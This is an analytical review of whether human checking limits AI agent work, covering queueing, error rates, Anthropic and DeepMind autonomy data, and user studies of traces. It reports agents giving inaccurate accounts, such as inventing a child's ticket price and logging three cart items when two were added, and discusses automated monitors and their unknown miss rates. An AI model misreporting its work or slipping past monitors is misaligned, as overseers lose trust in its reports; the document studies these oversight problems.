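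| Utilisation | New items per hour | Average time to finish a 30-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 hour |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5 hours |
| 99% | 1.98 | 50 hours |

Increasing the load from one item an hour to 1.8 makes the delay five times as long. A further 10 per cent increase multiplies the delay by ten, if the load continues for long enough. At 100 per cent of the reviewers' capacity, the queue grows without limit. A manager who keeps reviewers fully busy to avoid wasting their time will therefore get very slow reviews.

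Errors that reviewers miss add to the human workload when they have to be repaired later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, compare doing a task by hand, which takes about an hour, with reviewing an AI draft, which takes half an hour. In 15 per cent of cases, the reviewer misses an error that later takes more than two hours to repair. The average human time per task still falls from 60 minutes to 51, but the times vary far more, and one long repair delays all the tasks waiting behind it.

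With one new task every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes before work starts on the AI route and 33 minutes by hand. Including the work itself, both routes take about 93 minutes. When nine new tasks arrive every ten hours, the average wait is shorter on the AI route, at about three hours instead of five.

Their more worrying result is that a sensible reviewer with a long queue should read fewer drafts, because every minute spent on one delays all the others. In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common and the queue lengthens. A draft then merits review only if its chance of containing an error is at least 33 per cent, up from 11 per cent. This can happen even if the reviewer is neither lazy nor biased. Evidence from real offices would be needed to tell whether it happens there.

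### Small errors over many steps

An agent has more chances to go wrong in a long run. If each step is correct with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, the probability that every step is correct is about 37 per cent for 100 steps (0.99^100) and 13 per cent for 200 (0.99^200). This is the usual reason for having a person check long runs partway through.

Liang calculates how often a person would have to check an agent's work to keep each stretch at least 80 per cent likely to be free of errors. If each step is 99 per cent reliable, the person would have to check every 22 steps. A 200-step trace would need about nine checks, and a trace ten times as long would need ten times as many. By the same formula, 99.9 per cent reliability extends the interval to 223 steps, so a tenfold cut in the error rate makes checks about ten times rarer. This contradicts Liang's claim that better agents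 reduce the number of checks only slowly. The number of checks per task falls if the error rate shrinks faster than tasks grow.

The assumption that errors are independent is a strong one. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs of 200 steps each, and 90 runs have no errors while the other 10 have 20 errors each. The average error rate is 1 per cent per step, but 90 per cent of runs are free of errors, compared with about 13 per cent if errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster because some tasks are harder than others, and because one false belief can make every later step wrong.

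Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent corrects four out of five of its own mistakes, 99 per cent reliability per step becomes 99.8 per cent, and the chance of finishing a 200-step run with no uncorrected mistakes rises from 13 to 67 per cent. Many of the remaining mistakes will be harmless, such as opening the wrong file and closing it again. The 13 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often long runs succeed. But the reviewer's job is no easier when mistakes cluster, because each step after a false belief can look correct, as in the billing trace.

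### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 times 97 is 8,633 takes only a moment. Many valuable tasks are likewise easier to check than to do, which is the best reason to doubt premise 3. If people can check an answer directly, the length of the reasoning behind it does not matter. Catalini and colleagues accept this and give protein folding and new mathematical proofs as examples. They argue that people can use such results safely without understanding how the AI found them.

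The advantage depends on what the checker wants to know. The checker can quickly confirm that the billing repair fixed the complaint, but has to think of the customers the agent forgot to confirm that it harmed no one else. One example is enough to show that something exists or to refute a general claim. But a person may have to repeat much of the original search to confirm that a report omits nothing important or that a program has no serious fault.

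Human checking also depends on having something to check the work against. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out scientific research, found the most trustworthy results where an external test decided what counted as success. Formal proof is the clearest case, although a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended question. Other fields often lack an external test.

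One study of 24 working systems found that developers had released the code for 83 per cent of them, but had released the execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's chance choices) needed to reproduce a run for only 38 per cent. The sample is small and mainly covers computing research, but it suggests that some of the effort of checking comes from missing records, and that developers could reduce this effort by releasing them, without shortening any reasoning.

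### Using work that nobody has fully checked

Reviewers could check a random sample of AI outputs, as factories do with matches. This challenges premise 2, the claim that each piece needs a human check before use. If a reviewer picks 300 outputs at random and finds no faults, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the whole batch are faulty. The same 300 checks are enough for ten thousand outputs or ten million. Sampling therefore also greatly weakens premise 1, since output can grow a thousandfold without adding hours of review.

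The reviewer learns only an average fault rate, though. At a rate just under 1 per cent, ten million outputs could contain nearly 100,000 faulty ones, almost all of them unread. That may be acceptable for product descriptions but not for drug doses, and a random sample will probably miss a rare fault that does enormous damage. The estimate also no longer applies once the model or the kind of work changes. Catalini and colleagues regard sampling as inevitable because human checking cannot grow in line with machine output, but they count it as a loss of verified work, not a solution. Celik and Al-Hashimi are less concerned. They note that science has never checked every proposition and that trying to would stop it. They would concentrate checking on the claims that consequential decisions depend on. A well-chosen selection of items for human review can do better than a random one.

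Premise 2 also looks too strict when mistakes are easy to undo. A programmer can let an agent rewrite a test file, see whether anything breaks, and restore the old version with one command. Checking afterwards, or only when something goes wrong, may take less work than checking first.

This works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. *SARC* (2026), a design framework for governing agents, treats the cases that agents refer to people as a queue and compares the average wait with how long the action can still be reversed without extra cost. If the wait is longer, the human check comes too late to be useful. Suppose the billing repair goes live at 9 p.m. and the invoices go out at midnight. A reviewer with a five-hour queue will reach the repair at 2 a.m., when the company can still easily restore the old code but cannot unsend the invoices. Mistakes also become harder to undo as more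 work depends on them, which is how verification debt builds up.

### Do idle agents matter?

Fan-out counts a waiting agent as wasted, which would be right for a costly robot or a salaried employee. But a software agent waiting for review may use almost no computing power. A company could start 20 agents for a reviewer who can keep up with 5, and lose little by leaving the rest idle. One can therefore accept all four premises and still object to the conclusion people draw from them, that a shortage of reviewers makes more agents pointless.

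A reviewer who takes 5 minutes per item can approve at most 12 items an hour, whether 5 AI agents are waiting or 500. Extra agents help only if they improve what reaches the reviewer, for example by trying several solutions and submitting the best one, or by preparing evidence that makes the work quicker to check. Idle agents may cost little, but the delay still matters when the work is urgent.

### Can a machine do the checking?

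*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) accepts premise 1 but rejects premise 4. It argues that human reviewing capacity is fixed while the number of scientific claims keeps rising, so journals that keep AI out of reviewing will be overwhelmed. The paper proposes that AI systems carry out audits, such as running the submitted code and repeating experiments with different random seeds, rather than imitate reviewers' opinions.

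The usual defence of premise 4 is that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. Two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of errors will together miss only 4 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 20 per cent if they miss the same errors. In the latter case, the second check raises confidence without catching any more errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that companies could come to believe that more of their AI work is verified while its quality falls. Celik and Al-Hashimi likewise do not count agreement among several agents as independent evidence when the agents rely on the same sources or methods.

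This defence applies much more to one model's opinion of another's work than to running a program and seeing whether it fails. Catalini and colleagues avoid the difficulty by counting a check, such as a software test, as part of doing the work once a machine can carry it out. They reserve human verification for whatever nobody has yet learned to measure. That makes premise 4 close to true by definition, but it also means that human checking can shrink as people learn to measure more.

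Another defence is that the check exists to make a person responsible for the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that automated monitoring direct people's attention while a named person makes the final decision. No machine can take over that responsibility. But a person can be responsible for work without reading all of it, so this version of premise 4 does not by itself create a bottleneck. A manager could approve the billing repair based on the tests and a two-line summary. She would be fully accountable for it, even though the customers with two offices would still get the wrong bill.

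## How much autonomy do agents get at work, and where do they wait for people?

Records of real agent sessions can help test whether people are the slow step in AI work, but most of these records belong to the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published especially detailed figures on how long its agents run alone, how often users approve or interrupt them, how much of the company's own research Claude leads, and how long Claude waits for an answer.

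### Short turns and a few long runs

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The rest come from Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. In the API data, the researchers saw only individual tool calls and could not join them into sessions.

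Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the number of users doubled within weeks and partly because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

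Someone starting 50 turns a day would see one of these very long runs about once every 20 working days. In a typical exchange, the person still gets something back within a minute. But these exchanges can fill much of a working week. In a later report on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic put the average time people spend using Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

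At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default, but they could switch the requests off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. Beginners are "in the loop", approving each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. With experience, users move to being "on the loop", letting Claude run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

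That is plausible, but a rising interruption rate is weak evidence that people are watching closely. If experienced users start longer turns, each turn gives them more time to interrupt, and the rate per minute may not have risen. Harder tasks would also need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

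In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users interrupted Claude to supply missing context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases. They interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent, and because they had enough help to continue alone in 7 per cent. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they correct or inform Claude in about 3 per cent of turns. These figures don't measure how many mistakes they missed.

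Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35 per cent, was to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11 per cent of stops were requests for approval or confirmation. These stops help if they come at the right moment, but Anthropic could not establish whether they did. The billing agent, for example, did not ask whether a customer may hold two plans, though it had good reason to.

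The API data cover a wider range of work, although software engineering made up nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls in the sample. About 80 per cent of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87 per cent of calls on the simplest work to 67 per cent on complex work.

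Claude made all these classifications from the text around each call. When the researchers checked by hand, its classifications of calls as having no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when none was, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower. "In the loop" is also defined more loosely here than in Baum and Laux. An average over all calls can hide a risky minority. Claude scored one group of actions, putting bug fixes into live web applications, at 3.6 out of 10 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy. The billing repair would belong in that group.

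The February approval figures are already dated, because they describe people who had to choose to stop approving tool calls themselves. Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code subscribers from 14 August 2026, according to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026). In this mode an automatic classifier, rather than the user, approves most tool calls, so many users now never face that choice.

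### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were learning to trust models that could already do the work. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled among Anthropic staff, while human interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3.

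The company also points to tests by METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours about half of the time. By comparison, the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. The apparent gap has since grown because measured capability has risen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR result of at least 16 hours for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

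Anthropic itself warns that METR's hours and the minutes in an agent's turn are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs. A model that does a five-hour human task in 40 minutes could be working at the limit of its ability in a 40-minute turn, with no overhang.

A 50 per cent success rate is also a poor reason to let an agent work unsupervised. Suppose a task takes a person five hours and a failed attempt is worthless. Handing it to the agent saves two and a half hours on average, minus the time it takes to check whether the attempt succeeded. If checking takes three hours, the person would be better off doing the task without the agent.

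The smooth growth may also have come from people giving Claude harder jobs or from improvements to the product around the model, and Anthropic cannot separate these causes. Its internal success rates rely on Claude's own judgement of whether a task succeeded. Doubts remain about how well even much newer models do ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its overall index of capabilities.

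A user may stop an agent after 40 minutes because five hours of unread work would be too much to check. In that case, the gap exists because checking is the bottleneck, and more trust would not close it safely. The session data fit this explanation as well as they fit needless caution, so the term "overhang" may mislead by suggesting that users could grant more autonomy with no downside.

### How much AI research Claude leads

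Turn length is a poor measure of how much of a whole job an agent does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index for the work of building new models. It also gave figures on how the company oversees its agents and divides its computing power.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its entry for computer researchers is too vague to show what AI has taken over. So Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company, such as watching a training run for problems, and rated each from 0 to 5.

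| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 (marginal) | Occasional look-ups, ideas or polishing | The work, much as before |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3 (collaborates) | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4 (leads) | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve the output |
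| 5 (autonomous) | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI's researchers rated their list themselves and called the ratings quite subjective. Anthropic used an AI model to judge its own work. Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives the results for August 2026. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, which is level 4. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

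At least 64 per cent of the work was at level 3, where people direct the AI closely and make the decisions. Even at level 4, a person approves the output. We would expect this if Anthropic still wants a human check on nearly everything, although the level does not measure how much of the output that person has read.

The 26 per cent figure depends heavily on the judge's threshold between collaborating and leading, because most of the work falls just below it. A slightly lower threshold could raise the figure a great deal without any change in how people work. Park says that before outsiders could rely on the figure, they would need a method shared by several companies and a test of the judge by a third party or another company's model.

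The oversight figures show much less human involvement. On one internal platform alone, about 30,000 agents were active at the same time. Automated monitors covered all of the agents' actions and blocked one in 50,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week, or at most one for every 600 agents running at a given moment.

Full coverage means only that a monitor processed every action, so a tiny share of blocked actions could mean that the agents almost never do anything wrong or that the monitors miss most of it. Distinguishing the two requires the miss rate, so Park includes the detection rate for known misbehaviour among the things Anthropic would have to publish, along with attacks on the monitors by independent testers.

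These figures are compatible with the index because they concern different kinds of check. A researcher may approve an experiment's result while hardly anyone looks at the thousands of commands that produced it.

### A second lab and an outside assessment

Google DeepMind published a similar-looking figure in October 2026. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). About 12 per cent of changes needed neither, while Anthropic put none of its research at level 5.

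DeepMind's and Anthropic's figures are not directly comparable, so they don't show that DeepMind gives its agents more freedom. A code change can be a single line, whereas a research task may take weeks. DeepMind's 12 per cent might also include changes that an agent wrote without guidance and a person then approved, which would be level 4 on Anthropic's scale. Both companies report that AI does most of the writing and that people still take part in most of the work.

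They differed more on whether this has sped up their progress. In October, DeepMind reported no significant acceleration. But a month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises a study in which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.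 METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers cannot fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic's own estimate in August was lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The two estimates use different baselines, since METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's own past pace.

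Under Amdahl's law, work can go twice as fast even if people still spend as long as before on half of the original work, so a doubling does not rule out a human bottleneck. At four times the original pace, the part that AI cannot speed up could be at most a quarter of the original work. The next doubling would therefore be much stronger evidence against the bottleneck than the last one, provided that it came from AI assistance and not from more staff or computing power.

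### Agents that wait

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic believed by the middle of 2026 that human code review had become its bottleneck as Claude produced more code, and compared the situation to Amdahl's law.

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, tried to measure this across the company. They combined staff records, logs of agent use, calendars, internal messages and hiring managers' scorecards with interviews of 17 employees. By August, interactive agents logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees, tracked over time, also produced more as they adopted new AI tools. The researchers conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce.

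The most quoted figure on waiting is 80 per cent, but sources define it differently. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) describes it as the share of an interactive session that the agent spends idle until a person answers. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presents it as the share of session delays that come from waiting for people. In a one-hour session, the first definition means 48 minutes of waiting. The second would mean eight minutes if the session contained ten minutes of delays.

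Dominguez's version is probably right. Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also understood the study to show that agents spend more time waiting for human input than working. But an agent can be idle without its reviewer being overloaded. The user may be reading its output, attending to another agent, sitting in a meeting or asleep with the session still open. Only reading the output counts as checking, and a session log may contain the same gap in all four cases.

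The meaning of the six-to-one ratio also depends on whether the six hours include waiting. If they do, and agents wait for 80 per cent of them, the agents do only 1.2 hours of work for each employee hour. If the six hours are all active work, the same share of waiting implies 30 hours of open sessions for each employee hour, or about seven sessions open day and night for someone on a 40-hour week. The difference matters when using the ratio to estimate how much work there is to check.

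Reading time is a more direct measure of the burden. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce, before checking any of it. At about 5 tokens a second, the reading speed that Long and colleagues used for coding agents, 20 hours of reading comes to 360,000 tokens, or about 270,000 words.

The calculation shows that people in many ordinary office jobs, not only programmers with a dozen agents, already cannot review reasoning traces in full. No sensible employee would try to, and much of the text is of no use once the agent has moved on. People must be reading selected parts or samples, or trusting summaries, whatever the official procedure requires.

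### Meta-work

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". They build tools that show what their agents are doing and monitor the pipelines that pass work from one agent to the next, instead of doing tasks themselves or reading every result. Hiring managers now give more weight to candidates' autonomy and judgement relative to their technical knowledge of a field.

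Hochstein recognises a pattern from cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety research that dates from the early 1980s, which holds that automation changes people's work instead of simply reducing it. An employee who once wrote the billing code now maintains a dashboard of agents that write it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spent 20 per cent longer in meetings than a year before, though the rise may have nothing to do with agents, since the company was growing quickly.

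Meta-work could relieve the bottleneck or add to it. A good dashboard saves time on every later job, so the effort put into it is spread over more jobs as agents do more. But somebody has to maintain it and notice when a fault doesn't show up on it. It may also do little for the review itself, like the dashboard Long and colleagues tested.

Meta-work also changes the knowledge that oversight depends on. A person can monitor the billing pipeline without knowing the customers, but would then miss the agent's mistaken assumption about them. If companies hire more for judgement and less for knowledge of the field, they may find it easier to supervise many agents but harder to recognise a plausible error.

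### Is useful work waiting too?

Hochstein notes that the Anthropic study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is a serious gap in the argument from idle time, because idleness doesn't show that people are holding back work. An agent that answers within a minute and then waits an hour for the next request may be idle because its user already has what she needs.

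To show that people are the slow step, Wilmers and colleagues would need evidence that useful work is waiting along with the agents. One test would be to give some teams more time for review and see whether they finish more work that others use. If output stayed the same, the slow step would be elsewhere, perhaps in deciding what to build or waiting for customers. An idle share of 80 per cent is consistent with either result.

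In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Few described layoffs, though many companies were hiring less. If a firm has to redesign its jobs before it benefits from agents, time spent checking their work is only part of what slows it down.

### Companies as their own subjects

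Only Anthropic could have measured how long Claude Code's turns last or how often its users interrupt. Company logs are the best source for this kind of behaviour because they cover millions of sessions and do not rely on people's memory. They are also good for following a trend, as long as the definitions and the users stay roughly the same. But Claude Code's user base changed as it grew during the period Anthropic studied.

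Logs are much less useful for identifying causes. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees as they took up new tools, which removes fixed differences between people. But the models improved over the same months, and employees probably adopted a tool when they had work that suited it. None of these studies randomly assigned people to more or less autonomy. A fall in interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 per session could come from a better model, an easier mix of tasks or tired users.

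The most important quantity for oversight, the number of errors nobody noticed, is also missing from the logs, because an unnoticed error looks exactly like correct work. Surveying staff does not solve this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how employees used its models, and found that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted from its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

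Anthropic sells the product it is measuring, chooses which figures to publish and often has its own models classify the data. It also has a commercial interest in the finding that Claude could safely do more than users allow. The finding could still be true, and Anthropic published several facts that weaken it, but outsiders need access to the underlying material to settle the question. Anthropic says it will bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify measurements like these, and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR's assessment was redacted, so the public may still see only part of what these evaluators find.

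Anthropic's employees are unusual because they know the models well, work largely with text and code, and belong to a company that has organised itself around agents. Other workplaces may run into the same bottlenecks later, or not at all.

### Evidence from other workplaces

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

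This counts against a simple version of the bottleneck argument, in which more code leads either to a growing pile of unreviewed work or to a rush of visible failures. It is less reassuring about hidden errors, because developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault and traces it back. The billing repair would have counted as a success until the customers with two offices complained. An order to double output also gives people a reason to split their work into more, smaller changes.

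MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, so most of the extra activity did not lead to more software that people used.

Review is one possible reason for the gap, but the gap could occur even if review did not slow down. If writing code took 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast, Amdahl's law would give 1.3 times as many releases with every other stage taking as long as before. Those stages include review, but also design, testing and agreeing on what users want. The study is good evidence that a slower step limits the gain from writing code faster, but weak evidence about which step it is.

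Scientific publishing provides the clearest case of human reviewers being overloaded. Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before peer review, and moderators screen the submissions. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap in response to AI and complained of "thin papers of narrow scope".

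Here the work is clearly waiting for people, because the organisation responsible began to ration submissions. An author pays nothing for a moderator's time, so nothing discourages the author from submitting another paper, while a manager at a company who floods her own team with code has to deal with the delay. The cap did not stop the growth. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October. A limit per person has little effect if most of the increase comes from people who submit only one or two papers each.

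## Can people find the errors in a long reasoning trace?

People who cannot read everything their agents write still read some of it, and how useful that is depends on how many errors they find. Several research groups have measured this by showing people traces, some of which lead to wrong answers, and recording which answers they accept. Of these studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to ordinary office work. It covers three user studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser for its user. The system's trace contains the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

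### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

In the first study, twelve employees of a large technology company each used an agent to run three tasks at once. The agent had to add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to a shopping cart, save all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site to a file, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again.

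Not counting attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, participants working with the agent got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium sums wrong. The marking was generous because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. With the recipes, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the site's appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. One participant noticed that a recipe was missing and decided that five out of six was probably good enough.

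These figures are failure rates for the pair, so they combine the agent's mistakes with the person's. The aquarium task roughly shows the person's share. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer.

### How a sensible process reaches a wrong answer

The aquarium task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old who visit four times a year. With invented prices, a shortened trace might run:

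1. Annual passes cost $100 for an adult and $70 for a child.
2. A day ticket costs $40 for an adult. Children under three are free.
3. The page gives no day price for older children. Estimate $20.
4. Four visits cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 20) = $400.
5. Passes cost 100 + 100 + 70 = $270, so the family saves $130.

If the child's ticket really costs $30, the family saves $170. But the steps come in the order most people would choose, the arithmetic is right, and the adult prices match the screenshots. A reader who checks those things will find no errors in them and may well stop there. Only step 3 is wrong, and in a real trace it would be one sentence among dozens of clicks and page descriptions. A summary such as "compared four visits at daily prices with the cost of passes" would be accurate but leave out step 3.

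This makes it hard to choose how much detail to show. Participants called the full traces verbose and repetitive, and some struggled to find their place after working on something else. A shorter version is easier to follow, but it omits how the agent carried out each step, which is where the errors were.

A reader can catch some problems only by thinking of a question the agent never asked, as with the customers who pay for two offices. These problems do not appear as a false statement at any level of detail. For example, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and only two participants noticed. If residents paid $5 less for each ticket, a local family would save $110 instead of $170, even with the correct child's price. The real aquarium also charges different prices on different days. The three participants who noticed this each wanted a different calculation,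 using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display gave a short written justification with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for the answer, with ticks beside those completed. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum membership need not cover guests.

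Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used each display to judge finished answers to three tasks. Two of the three answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
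| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". People did worst on wrong answers when they used the flowchart, which shows little besides the process. That fits their explanation, but each display came with its own tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. People also took about a third longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often because they had lost track of what the agent did.

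Participants liked the list of assumptions, and one valued the specification because only it showed what the agent had failed to find. For the billing repair, the line "assumes one plan per customer" would probably have been enough for a programmer who knew the customers to find the error. But the researchers prepared all the displays by hand, and an automatic version would have to recognise step 4 of the billing trace as an assumption even though the agent had stated it as a fact.

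### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested an interface that linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption showed the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the 41.2-second difference is 0.67 standard deviations. Small samples tend to exaggerate effects, and correcting for this reduces the figure to 0.65, written as -0.65 because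 the time fell. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The figure of −0.65 covers only errors that people caught. Across all tasks, the new interface saved about 12 seconds (g = −0.29). Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent (g = 0.18), or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. When people missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85).

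The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants wrongly rejected with the old display but accepted with the new one. They missed the same number of errors with both displays, accepting 11 of the 24 wrong answers (46 per cent) each time. These are the only counts that fit the published averages.

With samples this small, the 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, are very wide. For speed the interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the interface could help a great deal or slow people down slightly. For accuracy it runs from −0.52 to 0.94. For confidence after a missed error it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because the formula treats the 22 missed errors as independent when they came from only twelve people. The rise in confidence justifies a larger study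 and caution with green ticks, which the interface displayed whenever the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

The miss rate may be higher in daily work. Many of these participants redid the task themselves, because they knew about agents, knew that some answers would be wrong, and could search the web. Several said they would not go to that much trouble for an everyday errand.

### Marking suspicious steps

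Another approach is to have software search the trace first and direct the reader to the steps that look wrong. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) first asked nine experienced users to find the errors in an example trace. Some users began with the plan, others with the key assumptions, and one watched for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. They complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. They also lost track of which statement supported which when the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier idea. They had to check facts against their own knowledge or search the web.

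The resulting tool, ReasonDiag, splits a trace into sentences and uses a language model to label each one's role, such as planning, computing or recalling a fact. It then links each checkable claim to the earlier claims it depends on. A fact-checking program compares factual claims with web sources. For logical steps, a language model translates the claim and its premises into formulas, and a solver tests whether the claim follows from the premises.

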